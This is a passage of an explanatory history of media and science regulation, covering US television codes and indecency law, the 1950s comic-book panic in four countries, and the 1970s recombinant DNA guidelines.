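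Broadcasters adopted a television code that took effect in March 1952, three months before a House subcommittee opened hearings on offensive programmes. A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held more hearings in 1954 and 1955, and its staff monitored Washington's four stations between 4 and 10 p.m. for a week. The senators called for more research and a presidential commission on the mass media. Congress passed no law against violent programmes.

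The television code lasted until 1983, but many stations did not subscribe to it, and subscribers that broke its rules risked only losing the right to display a seal. The code ended because the Justice Department sued over its limits on advertising, which the government said kept prices artificially high.

The research that politicians asked for came slowly. In Britain, the BBC's audience researchers proposed an inquiry in 1954, but its report, *Television and the Child* (Himmelweit, 1958), was not published until four years later. According to Orben, the study found that television did not make children more aggressive. But an American task force concluded in 1969 that television violence was one major contributor to violent behaviour.

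That year Senator John Pastore asked for a more authoritative answer, modelled on the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. The government set up a scientific committee and let broadcasters object to the nominees. NBC, ABC and the trade association struck out seven, including Albert Bandura, whose experiments had shown children copying an adult who beat up an inflatable doll. The committee then commissioned more than forty studies, of which two give a good idea of the evidence:

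- **An experiment.** Robert Liebert and Robert Baron showed 136 children aged five to nine a few minutes of either a violent crime series or a sports programme. The children then sat at a panel with two buttons and heard that one would help a child in the next room and the other would hurt that child. There was no other child. Those who had seen the violence pressed the "hurt" button for longer.
- **A long follow-up.** Monroe Lefkowitz, Leonard Eron and colleagues had asked about the viewing habits of 875 eight-year-olds in rural New York in 1960, and they traced 427 of them ten years later. Boys who had preferred violent programmes at eight were more aggressive at eighteen, by their classmates' account. The correlation was 0.31, which means that early viewing preferences accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Early aggression did not predict later viewing. The researchers found no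 such link among girls.

The experiment showed that violent television caused aggression, but it measured only how children used a button over a few minutes. Although the follow-up measured behaviour that mattered, it could not rule out that something else in the boys' lives had led to both their viewing and their aggression. In January 1972 the committee said the findings were a preliminary and tentative indication that violent television made some children more aggressive, mainly those already inclined to aggression. The *New York Times* headline called television violence harmless to the young. Two months later the Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, told Pastore's subcommittee that the evidence justified immediate action.

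Later reviews still disagreed about how strongly media violence is linked to aggression. In 1994, Haejung Paik and George Comstock pooled 217 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.3. In 2009, Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn corrected for journals' preference for positive results and found a correlation of 0.08. The evidence behind tobacco regulation was much stronger.

### The family hour and the seven words

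*Born Innocent*, an NBC film broadcast in September 1974, set off the next campaign. In the film, girls in a reformatory rape another inmate. Days after the broadcast, children attacked a nine-year-old girl in San Francisco in a similar way. Congressional committees demanded a plan from the FCC. Its chairman, Richard Wiley, met the heads of the networks and urged them to clean up their early-evening programmes. In 1975 the broadcasters' association amended its television code to keep programmes unsuitable for families off the air until nine o'clock in most of the country.

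Television writers and the producer Norman Lear sued, and in 1976 a federal judge, Warren Ferguson, ruled that Wiley had violated the First Amendment by using the threat of regulation to force the policy on broadcasters. An appeals court set the decision aside in 1979 because the writers should have complained to the FCC first, which left the constitutional question unresolved. By then the family hour was no longer binding. Nobody had sued Prall when he used much the same tactic in 1935.

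Indecent language was treated differently because Congress had already banned it. One afternoon in October 1973, a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played a monologue in which the comedian George Carlin repeated seven words that nobody could say on the air. The FCC received only one complaint, from a man who had heard the monologue in the car with his son, and put a warning in the station's file.

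In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) the Supreme Court upheld the FCC by five votes to four. The broadcast monologue was not obscene, and adults could legally buy it on a record. But the majority reasoned that broadcasting entered the home uninvited and that children too young to read could hear it. The FCC could therefore penalise indecent material when children were likely to be listening. This power covered sexual and excretory language but not violence, which was the subject of most of the hearings and nearly all the research.

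### The laws of 1990 and 1996

Congress passed two laws on children's television, neither of which banned violent scenes. The first followed a long campaign by Action for Children's Television, which Peggy Charren founded in Massachusetts in 1968. Charren mainly objected to advertising and the shortage of good programmes. The Children's Television Act of 1990 capped commercials during children's programmes at 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. It also required the FCC to consider, when renewing a television licence, whether the station had served children's educational needs. Some stations claimed that *The Flintstones* and *The Jetsons* met those needs. In 1996 the FCC set a guideline of three hours a week of programmes designed to educate.

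The second law was a response to violence on television. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required manufacturers to build a blocking device, the V-chip, into all but the smallest television sets. Parents could set it to block shows by their rating. Congress gave the industry a year to devise ratings, and if it didn't, the FCC would have a committee draw some up. Broadcasters introduced age categories in January 1997, as game publishers had done three years earlier, and most later added labels for violence, sex and language. Congress left the decision to parents and so avoided having to defend a ban on violent programmes in court.

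### What is still in force in 2026

| Rule | Legal force | Enforcement or use |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (1968) | Voluntary industry scheme | Most cinemas apply them. In a Federal Trade Commission test published in 2013, 24% of unaccompanied teenagers managed to buy tickets to R-rated films |
| Broadcast licensing (1927) | Federal law | Every station needs a licence, now for up to eight years. The FCC renews nearly all of them |
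| Indecency ban (1927, upheld 1978) | Federal law, applied from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | Fines are rare |
| Children's Television Act (1990) | Federal law | The FCC still fines stations over advertising, but it loosened the programming guideline in 2019 |
| V-chip (1996) | Federal law for manufacturers, voluntary ratings for broadcasters | Only 16% of parents had ever used the chip, according to a 2007 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation |

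The indecency ban is still law, but the FCC has enforced it unevenly. For nine years after *Pacifica*, the FCC pursued little beyond repeated use of Carlin's seven words. Enforcement surged after the 2004 Super Bowl, when Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast for about half a second. The FCC fined CBS $550,000, though an appeals court later threw out the fine, and Congress raised the maximum penalty tenfold, to $325,000 per violation. In 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled penalties against Fox and ABC because the FCC had not given them fair notice of its policy, but it left *Pacifica* in place. In 2015 the FCC proposed the new maximum fine against a Virginia station that had briefly shown a pornographic image in a news report. It has seldom acted since.

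Officials can still use licences to pressure broadcasters without issuing a fine. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, condemned remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel and suggested that stations carrying his show could face regulatory consequences. ABC suspended the show within hours and brought it back six days later.

Much of the audience now watches services that these rules do not cover. The FCC's indecency rules have never applied to cable channels or streaming services, which do not need a broadcast licence. In May 2025, according to the ratings company Nielsen, Americans for the first time spent more television time on streaming than on broadcast and cable combined.

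## Why did comic books face a code in one country and criminal law in others?

Parents, teachers and legislators in the United States, Canada, Britain and France feared that crime and horror comics were turning children into delinquents, and many of them quoted the same New York psychiatrist. American publishers responded in 1954 by censoring themselves under a code copied from Hollywood's Production Code. Canada and Britain made it a crime to sell certain comics, and France created a commission to oversee everything published for young people.

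The American constitution explains part of the difference, because the Supreme Court had made bans on crime stories hard to defend. The industry's location also mattered, because most publishers were based in New York, where a trade association could discipline them but Canadian police could not reach them.

### The comics trade and its critics

In the early 1950s, a comic book was a 32-page pamphlet that cost ten cents. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimated that the number of titles grew from about 150 in 1940 to more than 650 in 1953. It put 1953 sales at about 68 million copies a month and revenue at about $90 million a year. The committee was partly guessing, because many publishers did not report their sales. *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) gives a higher sales figure of about 1.2 billion copies a year,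 or 100 million a month. Market surveys of the time indicated that more than 90% of children read comics.

Crime and horror titles made up between a fifth and a quarter of comic book output. In one story the committee summarised, a girl of about eight shoots her father, puts the gun in her unconscious mother's hand and lies at the trial. The mother and her boyfriend go to the electric chair, and the girl winks at the reader.

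Teachers had complained since the 1930s that comics ruined children's reading. After the war, with juvenile crime in the news, psychiatrists joined them. The most prominent was Fredric Wertham, who treated delinquents in New York and first attacked comics in public at a medical symposium in March 1948. Later that year he called comics a "correspondence course in crime". He argued that they gave children criminal ideas, taught them the techniques and supplied an excuse. He also thought that normal children were the most at risk, whereas most experts who saw any danger thought it was to children who were already disturbed or delinquent.

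Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent* in the spring of 1954, and Reader's Digest ran an abridged version titled "Blueprints for Delinquency", according to HeinOnline's *Censorship and the Comics Code Authority* (2025). His definition of a crime comic covered nearly every comic on the newsstand, including *Superman* and stories in which cartoon animals hit each other. But he opposed outright censorship and wanted only a law against selling crime comics to children.

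The evidence was weak even by the standards of the day. In 1949 Frederic Thrasher, a professor who studied delinquency, objected that Wertham relied on a selected group of extreme cases. Wertham later said that he had studied thousands of children and compared delinquents with others, but he never published the figures. Without them his cases proved very little, because if nine children in ten read comics, nearly every delinquent would have read them even if comics did no harm.

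### What Wertham's files contained

The Library of Congress kept Wertham's papers closed to almost all researchers until 2010. Carol Tilley, who taught librarianship at the University of Illinois, was among the first to see them. She recalled in Boing Boing (2013) that she had gone to look for letters from librarians, but she found that Wertham's case notes did not match his book. Tilley's *Seducing the Innocent* (2012) concluded that he "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in SF Encyclopedia, *Wertham, Fredric*).

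A University of Illinois news release about her research gives several examples. Wertham described a 13-year-old boy, on probation for sexually abusing a younger boy, as especially devoted to *Batman*. According to the notes, the boy preferred *Superman*, *Crime Does Not Pay* and war comics, and the other boy had previously assaulted him. Wertham attributed remarks by a 15-year-old named Carlisle to what appear to be five different boys, and left out Carlisle's comment that he had learned about robbery at the cinema. He blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old called Dorothy without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had run away from home and could barely read. He had never met Dorothy, who was a colleague's patient.

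Amy Nyberg, a historian of the Comics Code, thinks it unfair to dismiss Wertham as a failed social scientist. He practised social psychiatry, which looks for the social and cultural influences on a patient's behaviour, but his magazine articles replaced that reasoning with anecdotes that would move readers. This is a fair defence of his decision to argue from cases rather than surveys, but it doesn't excuse changing the cases, because an argument based on what a few children said depends on reporting their words accurately.

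Tilley's discovery came too late to affect the outcome, and it probably would not have changed much in 1954. The senators discussed Thrasher's objections in their report, but decided that the country should not delay precautions until researchers had worked out exactly what comics did to children.

### Three days of hearings

A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings on comics in New York on 21 and 22 April and 4 June 1954. Its chairman, Robert Hendrickson, opened by saying that its members were not "blue-nosed censors". The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham testified that Hitler was "a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". Another psychiatrist, Lauretta Bender, had made Superman capes with her young patients and had seen no injuries worse than bumps.

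William Gaines, the industry's best-known witness, did not help its case. He published EC, a line of horror comics that included *The Haunt of Fear*. Senator Estes Kefauver showed him one of his covers, with a bloody axe and a woman's severed head, and asked whether it was in good taste. Gaines said that it was, for a horror comic, and the exchange reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The subcommittee also found that the Child Study Association, a respected body that had reviewed comics fairly favorably, took donations from a major publisher, which also paid the association's staff member who wrote about comics.

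The senators' report of March 1955 "flatly rejects all suggestions of governmental censorship". The senators instead considered who in the trade could screen comics. Around 100,000 newsdealers sold them, but they received mixed bundles of magazines and had no time to inspect them. The dealers' suppliers, about 1,350 wholesale branches, were too numerous to act as censors. But only 13 national distributors handled comics, and they often advanced publishers up to a quarter of an issue's expected earnings. The senators put the main responsibility on the publishers and these distributors. They warned that if self-regulation failed, "other ways and means must- and will- be found".

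### *Winters v. New York* and the state laws

*Winters*, the 1948 case that struck down New York's law against crime magazines, had already shown how difficult a ban would be. The New York courts had tried to save the law by limiting it to stories of bloodshed and lust "so massed" that they might incite crime. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that no publisher could tell when stories had become massed enough to be illegal. Justice Stanley Reed also wrote that "what is one man's amusement, teaches another's doctrine," rejecting the idea that free speech protected only serious writing.

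The *Winters* decision threatened similar laws in other states, but the Court said that states could still legislate against the evils they saw in such magazines if the law was clear. According to History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, many legislatures debated comics bills for several years without passing them, partly because of the ruling. But Moore's *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent* traces laws covering comics in 26 states, counting Alaska, which was then a territory. Fifteen of them acted in 1955 alone, after the publishers had adopted their code, though the code may have helped to keep Congress from legislating.

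Some of these laws banned the sale of crime or obscene comics to anyone, and others only to minors. Still others banned tie-in sales, in which a wholesaler made newsdealers take horror comics to get popular magazines such as *Time*. Many legislators plainly drafted their laws with the courts in mind, either attaching comics to existing obscenity statutes, which were easier to defend, or listing the forbidden contents in detail. California's definition of a horror comic, for example, included depictions of "assault with caustic chemicals". Pennsylvania's governor signed a ban on sales to minors in 1956 while conceding that nobody could demonstrate the link between comics and delinquency statistically.

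Courts overturned the more ambitious laws. Washington State required a licence to sell comics and made distributors send copies to a state official for review, until the state's supreme court struck down the licensing scheme in 1958. The next year, California's supreme court struck down a Los Angeles County ordinance against selling crime comics to children. Nebraska's officials had foreseen such rulings and kept to their old obscenity law.

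### How the Comics Code worked

The publishers had tried a code before. In July 1948 a trade association adopted six rules and a seal of approval, but only 12 publishers joined, and they produced about a third of all comics. Dell, the largest publisher, which sold no horror, refused because it did not want its comics to carry the same seal as crime comics. Members gradually left, and in 1950 the association stopped reviewing comics, though some publishers went on printing the seal.

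In October 1954 most of the industry formed the Comics Magazine Association of America and adopted a much stricter code of 41 provisions. It hired Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, to enforce them. The process had four steps:

1. The publisher sent each issue to Murphy's office, the Comics Code Authority, before printing it.
2. Murphy and five reviewers, all of them women, checked the words and drawings. They could pass the issue, reject it or ask for changes.
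3. The publisher made the changes and printed the Authority's seal on the cover.
4. Wholesalers looked for the seal and refused to carry comics without it. They made exceptions for Dell and for *Classics Illustrated*, a series of adapted novels.

The fourth step gave the Code its force. The senators had thought it impractical for wholesalers to judge a comic's contents, but with a seal, wholesalers only had to check the cover.

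The rules covered much more than gore. Good had to triumph over evil "in every instance", and no story could encourage disrespect for the police. Publishers could not use "horror" or "terror" in a title, and the word "crime" could not be much larger than the words around it. The Code banned vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead. Stories could not treat divorce humorously, and artists had to draw women without exaggeration. By 29 December 1954, two months after the Code's adoption, Murphy had ordered changes to 5,656 drawings. He said a quarter of the changes were to "de-emphasize feminine curves".

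Gaines at first refused to join, but gave in when wholesalers would not handle his comics. He resigned a year later, after a dispute over a science-fiction story. Gaines said Murphy's office objected to a black astronaut with sweat on his face, but Nyberg has found two other versions of the dispute. Gaines closed his comics but kept *Mad*, which did not need the seal because he had turned it into a magazine.

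### Did the Code shrink the industry?

Moore cites figures from the media historian Shawna Kidman showing that comics sales fell by half between 1954 and 1955. Half the publishers had gone by 1956, and the number of monthly titles dropped from about 600 to about 200. McGinnis reports in *Bogeymen and the Law* that 24 of the 29 firms Wertham had attacked by name soon stopped publishing.

The Code cannot explain all of this, because crime and horror comics made up at most a quarter of the output. Nyberg also blames distribution problems and television, which was taking away young readers.

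The timing suggests that television wasn't the main cause of the crash. Between 1950 and 1953, the share of American homes with a set rose from about 9% to 45%, yet the number of comics titles and the industry's revenue both more than doubled. Distribution problems don't explain the crash much better, because American News, which ran some 400 wholesale branches, left the business in 1957, after most of the damage was done. The Code and the local boycotts around it seem more likely to have caused the sudden fall in 1954 and 1955, when the industry was overextended. A typical publisher had to sell about 65% of a print run to break even, so a modest loss of readers or newsstands could end a title.

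Television better explains why the readers never came back. The publishers relaxed the Code in 1971 and abandoned it in 2011, but the 300 best-selling comics together still sold fewer than seven million copies in January 2013.

### How the Code ended

Marvel Comics prompted the first revision of the code when it asked permission in 1970 to publish a Spider-Man story about drug abuse. The association refused but began reviewing its rules. The new code, which took effect in February 1971, allowed horror stories but not the word "horror" in a title. It also relaxed the rules on crime and sex and set out how comics could portray drugs. Marvel published its story without the seal and promised the other publishers not to do so again.

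A new way of selling comics soon made the seal less important. From about 1973, specialist distributors took orders from comic shops and supplied them directly. These shops did not require the seal, so new publishers could sell comics for adults without submitting them for review. Even the association's members created separate lines for the shops. After DC Comics called the 1971 code an embarrassment, the members adopted a looser one in 1989, with general principles for the public and detailed guidelines that they kept secret.

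The wholesalers' power over the trade shrank as ordinary shops stopped stocking comics. Marvel left the Code in 2001 and began rating its own titles. DC dropped the seal in January 2011, and Archie Comics, the last publisher using it, soon followed. The Code had lasted 56 years, 22 years longer than the film code it was modeled on.

### Canada's crime-comics offence

Canada chose criminal law five years before the American code. Davie Fulton, a Conservative member of parliament from British Columbia, raised the subject of crime comics in June 1948 after parent-teacher associations in his province organised a letter-writing campaign. The justice minister, James Ilsley, disliked the comics but refused to ban them. He had consulted judges, senior police and mental-health officials, who thought the comics were merely vulgar, and he said it would not be responsible to create a crime without evidence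 of harm.

That November, two boys aged 11 and 13 put on masks and tried to hold up a car near Dawson Creek, British Columbia, with a stolen rifle. They shot the driver, James Watson, who died four days later. *Dick Tracy Gets Smacked Down* (Burchill, 2015) recounts that the boys admitted to reading dozens of comics a week and that the magistrate and prosecutor called for action against comics. Fulton used the killing to argue for his bill, citing it in Parliament along with long passages from Wertham. The bill passed in December 1949.

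Members of parliament made the bill harsher during debate. Ilsley's draft had covered only comics likely to lead young people into crime or corrupt their morals, and the existing offence applied only to people who sold such things knowingly. Parliament dropped both conditions. The final law made it a crime to publish or sell any magazine or book that "exclusively or substantially" depicted crimes in pictures, even if the seller didn't know what was in it. Everyone in the debate claimed to oppose censorship, by which they meant a censorship board, and preferred to leave the decisions to juries.

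Officials made little use of the law. McGinnis found only four reported cases and three unreported ones, all from the first half of the 1950s. In a 1953 test case, Winnipeg police bought an issue of *Dick Tracy*, a detective comic, at Abe Roher's lunch counter. The court fined Roher five dollars. The chief justice of Manitoba upheld the conviction and said that teaching children to read with comics was like starting them on home-brewed alcohol. In 1955, a Montreal judge imposed the heaviest penalties, fining three distributors $1,000 each.

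Fulton described the results to the American senators on the last day of their hearings. He said crime comics had almost vanished from Canadian newsstands within about a year, but "girlie" magazines took their place and then the crime comics came back. Most of the publishers were in the United States, where Canada could not prosecute them, and customs officers did not want to act as censors. The senators cited his testimony as a reason not to try a ban themselves.

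The law then went unused for three decades. In 1987 police in Calgary seized 92 comics from a shop and first charged the owner under it, but soon switched to an ordinary obscenity charge. Parliament repealed the offence in December 2018, after 69 years, through the Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code* (2018), which removed obsolete, redundant or constitutionally doubtful provisions. Burchill notes that recorded cases of juvenile delinquency in Canada more than quadrupled between 1950 and 1969, while the number of children only doubled. Such records depend partly on how the police behave, but they don't support the idea that removing crime comics would reduce delinquency.

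### Britain's temporary Act

American troops brought comics to Britain during the war. Afterwards a shortage of dollars limited imports, so British firms printed American stories. Communists were among the first to campaign against the comics, which they saw as an American cultural invasion, and teachers and churches soon joined them.

The *Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act 1955* covers works consisting mainly of picture stories that show crimes, violence, cruelty or "repulsive or horrible" incidents in a way that would tend to corrupt a child. The Act kept the test of harm that Canada had removed. It lets police search for such works and bans importing them. In England and Wales, a prosecution needs the Attorney General's consent, so campaigners cannot bring cases on their own.

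Parliament was unsure enough of the law to give it an expiry date at the end of 1965. Annual bills extended it from 1965 to 1968, and the Expiring Laws Bill of November 1969 made it permanent, according to *Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act 1955*, an index page in Hansard, the official record of debates. Parliament kept the law even though a minister had told the Commons only months earlier that there had been no cases in five years, as Hansard's *Harmful Publications (Prosecutions)* records.

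The first two prosecutions followed in 1970, according to Hansard (1974). By December 1982, officials had referred 48 cases involving horror comics to the Director of Public Prosecutions. Only those two prosecutions had finished, both with convictions, and a third was pending, according to Hansard (1982). The Act was still on the statute book in 2023.

### France's review commission

France passed its law on publications for young people on 16 July 1949. Communists and Catholics had both pressed for legislation because they worried about delinquency and American influence on French children, but the Communists voted against the final text because it did not restrict foreign comics. The law bars publications for the young from presenting crime, theft, laziness, cowardice or debauchery favourably. A commission attached to the justice ministry reviews them after they appear and can warn publishers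 or recommend prosecution. Its members objected strongly to *Tarzan*, whose publisher stopped the magazine in 1952.

The law also lets the interior minister ban sales to minors of any publication judged dangerous to them, even one written for adults. This power has kept the law in use long after the alarm over comics faded. In November 1970 the minister used it against the satirical weekly *Hara-Kiri*, which had mocked the death of Charles de Gaulle, and the staff relaunched it as *Charlie Hebdo*. In July 2023 another minister used it to ban sales to minors of a sexually explicit novel for teenagers.

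### Why the outcomes differed

| Country | Main restriction | In force | Outcome after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Comics Code | 1954–2011 | Industry code, still binding on comics sold through wholesalers |
| Canada | Crime-comics offence | 1949–2018 | Dormant law |
| Britain | Harmful Publications Act | Since 1955 | Almost dormant law |
| France | Law on publications for young people | Since 1949 | Enforced law |

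In the 1950s, no court in Canada or Britain could have struck down a comics law for violating freedom of speech. Canada did not adopt its Charter of Rights until 1982. A parliament could therefore respond to worried parents by passing a criminal law quickly and easily, as Canada's did. In the United States, it was safer for legislators to threaten a law than to pass one, because publishers could not challenge a threat in court.

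A criminal law can be enforced only if a police officer notices the comic and a prosecutor thinks the case is worth bringing. The American and French systems relied on people whose regular job was to read comics, which probably explains why they stayed active much longer.

Although Canada and Britain brought few prosecutions, their laws must have led some sellers to drop crime comics to avoid trouble, as Canadian newsdealers seem to have done in 1950. But both countries depended heavily on American stories, and from late 1954 Murphy's office in New York was removing the crime and horror from them. In November 1955 the Home Secretary said that he had received only one complaint since the Act came into force in June (Hansard, 1955). The Director of Public Prosecutions had learned of three other works, but the Attorney General did not think any of them called for a prosecution.

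## How did fear of recombinant DNA turn into rules?

The alarm over recombinant DNA began among the biologists developing the technique, whereas most campaigners against novels, films and comics came from outside the trades they wanted to control. The biologists suspended some of their experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety principles in 1975. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in the United States, turned those principles into conditions for its grants. Congress debated a law but never passed one, and the grant conditions still apply half a century later. After genetically modified crops reached farms in the 1990s, the United States let them spread with few special rules, while the European Union kept nearly all of them out of its fields.

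### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They cut the pieces with enzymes that leave matching ends that can join, and often insert the gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid passes the gene on when it divides. It may also make the protein the gene encodes, which is how drug companies now produce human insulin.

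Much of the worry arose because the standard laboratory bacterium was *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Yi (2025), a historian of science, traces the first concern to the summer of 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from the tumour virus SV40 into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes might harm the people who handled them. Berg could not rule this out, so he held off on the experiment.

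According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had also noticed that more and more newcomers to the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had not learned the safety habits of microbiologists.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a plasmid carrying a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the gene worked there. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* under the title *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

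- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They also asked the NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any experimental data existed. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

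The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. More than 140 scientists from 13 countries attended, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted everyone to get on with their experiments and heckled that nobody could measure the risks.

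*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the compromise that most participants accepted. Research would resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The rules would start strict and change as evidence came in. Laboratories would use both physical barriers and biological ones, meaning bacteria bred to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would still have to wait, including any that cloned toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

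Cobb thinks the participants accepted these limits because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones. Hollywood and the comics publishers had adopted their codes for the same reason.

### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

The NIH issued its Guidelines in the summer of 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment.

| Level | What it required |
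|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | A laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
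| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals |

Each institution had to set up a committee to review its experiments, and a national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised the NIH on the rules.

The NIH enforced the Guidelines through its grants, which a laboratory could lose if it broke the rules. This made research funding a point of control, much as the big studios' cinemas had been for the Production Code. Because the Guidelines were not a law, a company that paid for its own experiments could ignore them.

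Even among grant holders, enforcement depended on someone reporting a breach. *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article by Chira in Harvard's student newspaper, describes the case of Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher accused of doing experiments that required more containment than his laboratory had. The matter became known only when a local citizen complained to the NIH. Investigators concluded that Thomas had essentially followed the Guidelines but had not obtained the agency's approval.

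### Cambridge makes the Guidelines law

Harvard's plan for a special laboratory brought the dispute to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. The first public hearing, on 23 June 1976, opened with high-school students singing "This Land Is Your Land". The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that one city official came dressed as the American flag.

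On 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments at containment levels P3 and P4, and later extended it until February. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by a group of activists in Boston, objected that work at the lower levels could continue. Nobody had measured how much safer those experiments were, and they went ahead without the physical barriers that protected people from P3 and P4 experiments.

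The council also appointed a review board of nine citizens, none of them a research scientist. The board spent the autumn on the question and recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, with some additions. On 7 February 1977 the council agreed, 9–0. Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Experiments at P3 had to use at least an EK2 strain, and anything more hazardous was illegal. Institutions had to try to monitor their workers' gut bacteria for escaped organisms. A city committee could inspect laboratories, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

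The nine members of the board ended up with rules close to the scientists' own. The vote is good evidence against the fear, common among scientists at the time, that ordinary citizens would prohibit what they didn't understand.

Maryland and New York regulated recombinant DNA research, as did five towns and cities besides Cambridge, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017). The five were Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Amherst and Waltham in Massachusetts, and Princeton in New Jersey. The National Library of Medicine wrongly states that no state or local controls became law.

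### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy complained after Asilomar that the scientists were making public policy in private. His first bill, for a commission to study new biomedical science, passed the Senate in May 1976 but not the House. Spivak and colleagues count 14 further bills on recombinant DNA by the end of 1978, none of which became law.

Kennedy's main bill of 1977 would have created an 11-member national commission to set safety standards, license laboratories and fine violators. Six members had to be non-biologists. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported that Harlyn Halvorson, a recent president of the American Society for Microbiology, thought the commission an expensive and unnecessary bureaucracy and disliked how much authority the bill gave to lay people. More than two dozen scientific groups endorsed a rival set of principles, which would have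 left regulation to the existing health department.

By then many of the scientists who had raised the alarm had withdrawn their warnings. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had helped draft the safety rules, wrote to the NIH's director with evidence for relaxing them. The 1973 Gordon Conference had originally asked the academy to act. In June 1977, 137 participants in that year's conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation.

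In early 1978 the House considered a simpler bill. Burke Zimmerman, a subcommittee staff member, explained in a briefing paper, *The Recombinant DNA Act* (1978), that it would apply the safety sections of the Guidelines to everyone for two years, with federal inspections and civil fines of $5,000. The NIH's director endorsed the bill. Zimmerman believed that nobody in Congress had ever seriously disputed the standards and that the 1977 bills had failed because of amendments about procedure.

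The one large disagreement was over whether the federal rules should override local ones. The House bill allowed stricter local rules only if they were necessary to protect health or the environment. Harvard, still resentful about the Cambridge moratorium, lobbied hard for a strong override. It helped found Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. Environmental groups opposed the override, and so did Kennedy, who wanted towns to be free to set tougher standards. Chira reported in June 1978 that Kennedy was losing interest in his own bill. Kennedy had asked the health secretary to consider imposing the Guidelines under an existing law on communicable disease, but the department's lawyers advised that this might exceed the secretary's powers.

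Spivak and colleagues suggest that the promise of the science helped to defeat regulation, citing the laboratory production of human insulin. But Genentech announced that success in September 1978, long after the bills had stalled. The scientists' change of mind and the fight over local rules fit the dates better. The Guidelines probably also made the bills less urgent, because the bills would mainly have extended rules that nearly all American laboratories in the field already followed.

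### How the Guidelines loosened

The case for relaxing the rules rested partly on what specialists knew about *E. coli* K-12. Experts on gut bacteria who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that an accidental gene transfer was very unlikely to turn this strain into an epidemic germ. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH then led a direct test. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice. The bacteria did not infect the mice, according to results published in 1979.

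Critics suspected a political motive when the NIH proposed lower containment levels in 1978. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth called the move an attempt to soften the standards before Congress could write them into law. The NIH replied that its proposals predated the bills. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the agency had no programme to measure the risks and predicted that the restrictions would only be loosened. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) covers the Falmouth meeting in a chapter titled "Defusing the Controversy".

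As King expected, the NIH relaxed the Guidelines in several steps from 1979, and by the early 1980s most work with K-12 was exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory practice. The suspicion about timing was also reasonable, because the polyoma results came after the first proposals. But nobody has since traced an epidemic to the kind of experiment that worried Berg in 1974, so the early estimates of risk look much too high.

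In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines voluntary, but the NIH kept them compulsory.

### What still binds laboratories in 2026

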